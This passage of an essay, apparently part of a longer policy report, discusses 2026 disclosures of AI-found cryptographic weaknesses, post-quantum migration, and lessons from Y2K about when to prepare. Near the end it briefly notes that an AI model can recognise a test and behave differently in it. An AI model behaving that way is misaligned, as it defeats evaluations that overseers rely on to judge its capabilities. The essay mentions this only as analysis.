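These plans assumed the danger would come from quantum computers. On 2 December 2026, in a statement published by NSA, the agency and two other US bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but said that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. That day NSA also told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their switch. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

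Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies moved the completion of their own switch from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, and will finish their critical systems sooner.

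The companies ended this deferral because of an observation, though nobody outside them knows whether they had chosen the trigger in advance. The deferral also depended on work others had done for a different reason. NIST had published its first post-quantum standards in 2024 to protect against quantum computers, so a replacement was ready when AI found flaws in the older methods. American flu planners were similarly lucky in 2009, when systems they had built for H5N1 proved useful against H1N1.

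Other organisations probably cannot move as quickly as Anthropic and OpenAI, which are young companies and presumably have less old equipment than a bank or a government department. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Waiting therefore saves little on new purchases and may mean buying the equipment twice. For old equipment that owners cannot upgrade yet, NSA's guidance suggests larger versions of established methods as a stopgap. Like windowing in Y2K, this gives owners more time but leaves the full repair for later, and the larger versions would not stop a quantum computer.

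The public has little information to judge how urgent this is. Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected methods. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, notes that they have not revealed whether the discoveries break those methods or only weaken some of the assumptions behind them. Experts quoted by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly.

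The reason for secrecy is that publishing the details would help attackers before anyone could switch. But *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that people without solid information are panicking, and that panic is an expensive way to carry out major computer upgrades. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also recommended a "measured approach" for most users, while urging organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to go faster. The secrecy is also incomplete, because attackers now know that there is something to find and that AI can find it.

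People also dispute whether the companies should be looking for weaknesses at all. Soghoian, citing Reuters, writes that the NSA has shut down the labs' AI cryptography research and proposed rules for resuming it. The joint statement defends the research on the grounds that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies have an interest in this argument, but it is a strong one. Stopping the research would be like a council no longer reading its tide gauge, which would not slow the sea. But research can leak a method of attack, while a tide gauge can't leak a method of flooding the town, so a ban on publishing methods is easier to defend than a ban on looking for weaknesses.

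### When the new defence may also be weak

A replacement method can also have flaws. In July 2026 an Anthropic model significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method not yet used in live systems, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Anyone who had adopted HAWK early would have had to start again.

A few days before the government's warning in December, Anthropic published results that weaken the mathematics behind two of NIST's finished standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic reported no practical attack but said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. These results are unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses in older methods. NIST (2026) examined Anthropic's results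 and remains confident in its standards, and NSA has announced no plan to drop ML-KEM.

The risk is a little like strain mismatch in a flu vaccine. But an organisation that keeps its old encryption is also at risk, because it relies on methods that a quantum computer would break and that may include the ones with undisclosed weaknesses. For most organisations, a new standard is still the better choice, even with a theoretical doubt about it. Some services use an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to break both.

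HAWK's failure also supports staging, because the weakness came to light during testing, when few people had anything to lose. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued in July, before the December announcements, that there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world is in the middle of choosing new methods. He made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems that encryption depends on.

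Otto's article calls agility, the ability to replace an encryption method quickly, the real measure of readiness. Agility requires knowing where each method is in use and building systems so that changing a method does not interrupt the business. One of the people who recommend it works for a company that sells such services, but the logic is sound, because agility shortens the lead time for every later switch, including one to a method that nobody has invented yet. An inventory of the methods in use is a good first stage because it is useful whichever standard survives. However, the June order does not require official guidance on what a product's list of encryption methods should contain until March 2027, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to be well into their own switch by then.

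### Whether waiting will make defence cheaper

The best argument for waiting comes from Y2K, when better tools made late repairs much cheaper. AI may do the same for security. In their letter of August 2026, the companies claimed that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that had built up for years, and described the present as a "defenders' window". A small hospital that cannot afford specialists today might be able to use AI to check its software two years from now.

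Y2K tools helped only the people repairing the bug, whereas an AI system that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as owners. Once a supplier publishes a repair, attackers can study it to identify the flaw and target customers who have not installed it. Other people's repairs therefore benefited organisations that started late on Y2K, but can make those that start late on security easier targets.

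Waiting for the price to fall is also worth less than it seems if the warning may come too late, as the worked example of the council's defence showed. For AI threats, nobody can estimate the chance of a timely warning with much confidence.

Early rules have drawbacks too. A law that required a particular test or filter could force companies to keep using it after it no longer suited newer models, taking up staff time that could go to something better. *New Initials, Old Issues* (Loeb, 2026) describes an example from Y2K. A US federal standard from 1968 specified six-digit dates, with two digits for the year. It allowed four-digit years for information that covered more than one century, but most people followed the main rule, which remained in use after storage was no longer expensive enough to justify it.

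That is a reason to be selective about which rules to write early, but a poor reason to write none, because the industry's own habits can become as hard to change as rules. Rules that require an inventory, a report of serious incidents or the ability to replace a part should stay useful longer than rules that name a method.

The case for caution is strongest for *model weights*, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Once a developer publishes them, people can copy them and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot get them back. Publishing is therefore irreversible, like building Henry's road through the forest, whereas a developer who holds the weights for another six months can still publish them later. Waiting also keeps the model from independent researchers and from defenders with little money, who use open models too. For most models that drawback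 probably outweighs the benefit of waiting, but six months of testing seems worthwhile for a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon.

### Comparing AI with Y2K

Loeb's essay is the most direct recent comparison of Y2K and AI. He argues that talk of AI ending the world can distract people from the duller danger of organisations building AI into banking, telecommunications and energy to save money, much as programmers once dropped two digits from the year. People who refuse to use AI may come to depend on it anyway. He asks which of today's harmless-looking technical standards will cause trouble in thirty years.

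The comparison with Y2K works well for hidden dependence, because many companies now do not know where they use encryption, just as companies in the 1990s did not know where their systems used dates. Loeb is less helpful on when to prepare. He calls Y2K a challenge "successfully met" without addressing Quiggin's argument that most of the repairs were unnecessary, and he accepts that Y2K cannot show whether AI will end the world. His evidence also concerns systems that fail by accident, so it offers little guidance on attackers who choose when to strike.

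*Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a blog post by a specialist in software maintenance, uses Thomas's lecture to argue that the world should repeat what it did for Y2K if it faces a similar problem with advanced AI. The post acknowledges that Y2K differed from AI in having no adversary, so a bank that had finished its repairs could send its consultants home without fearing a new variant of the bug. Y2K also had a definite end date, and anyone could change a computer's clock to see what would happen if nothing was done.

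None of these advantages carries over fully to AI. The last carries over in part, because AI models can be tested. Anthropic and OpenAI checked what unreleased models could do to encryption, much like Chrysler set its factory clocks forward to see what would happen. But an AI model can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, which Chrysler's security system could not do. Chrysler also had the advantage of knowing exactly which date to test.

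A commenter on the post adds that Y2K needed a one-off investment within about three years, while decisions about COVID-19 took about three weeks and people then had to keep up the effort indefinitely. Another commenter objects that some Y2K repairs were enormous, but the distinction between one-off and ongoing work is still useful. Switching encryption is mostly a large one-off job, while defending a hospital against hackers or keeping a dangerous capability out of the wrong hands is ongoing.

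Late starters may benefit from other people's work on encryption, as they did in Y2K. The eight companies that endorsed the switch run much of the internet's shared equipment, and a small firm that rents its computing from one of them may get most of the new protection through its supplier's updates. Horne's advice to find out what a cloud provider is planning suits such a firm. A bank or an army that has written its own software over forty years has far too much to check at the last minute, as AT&T did before 2000, but unlike AT&T it can't be sure when the deadline is.
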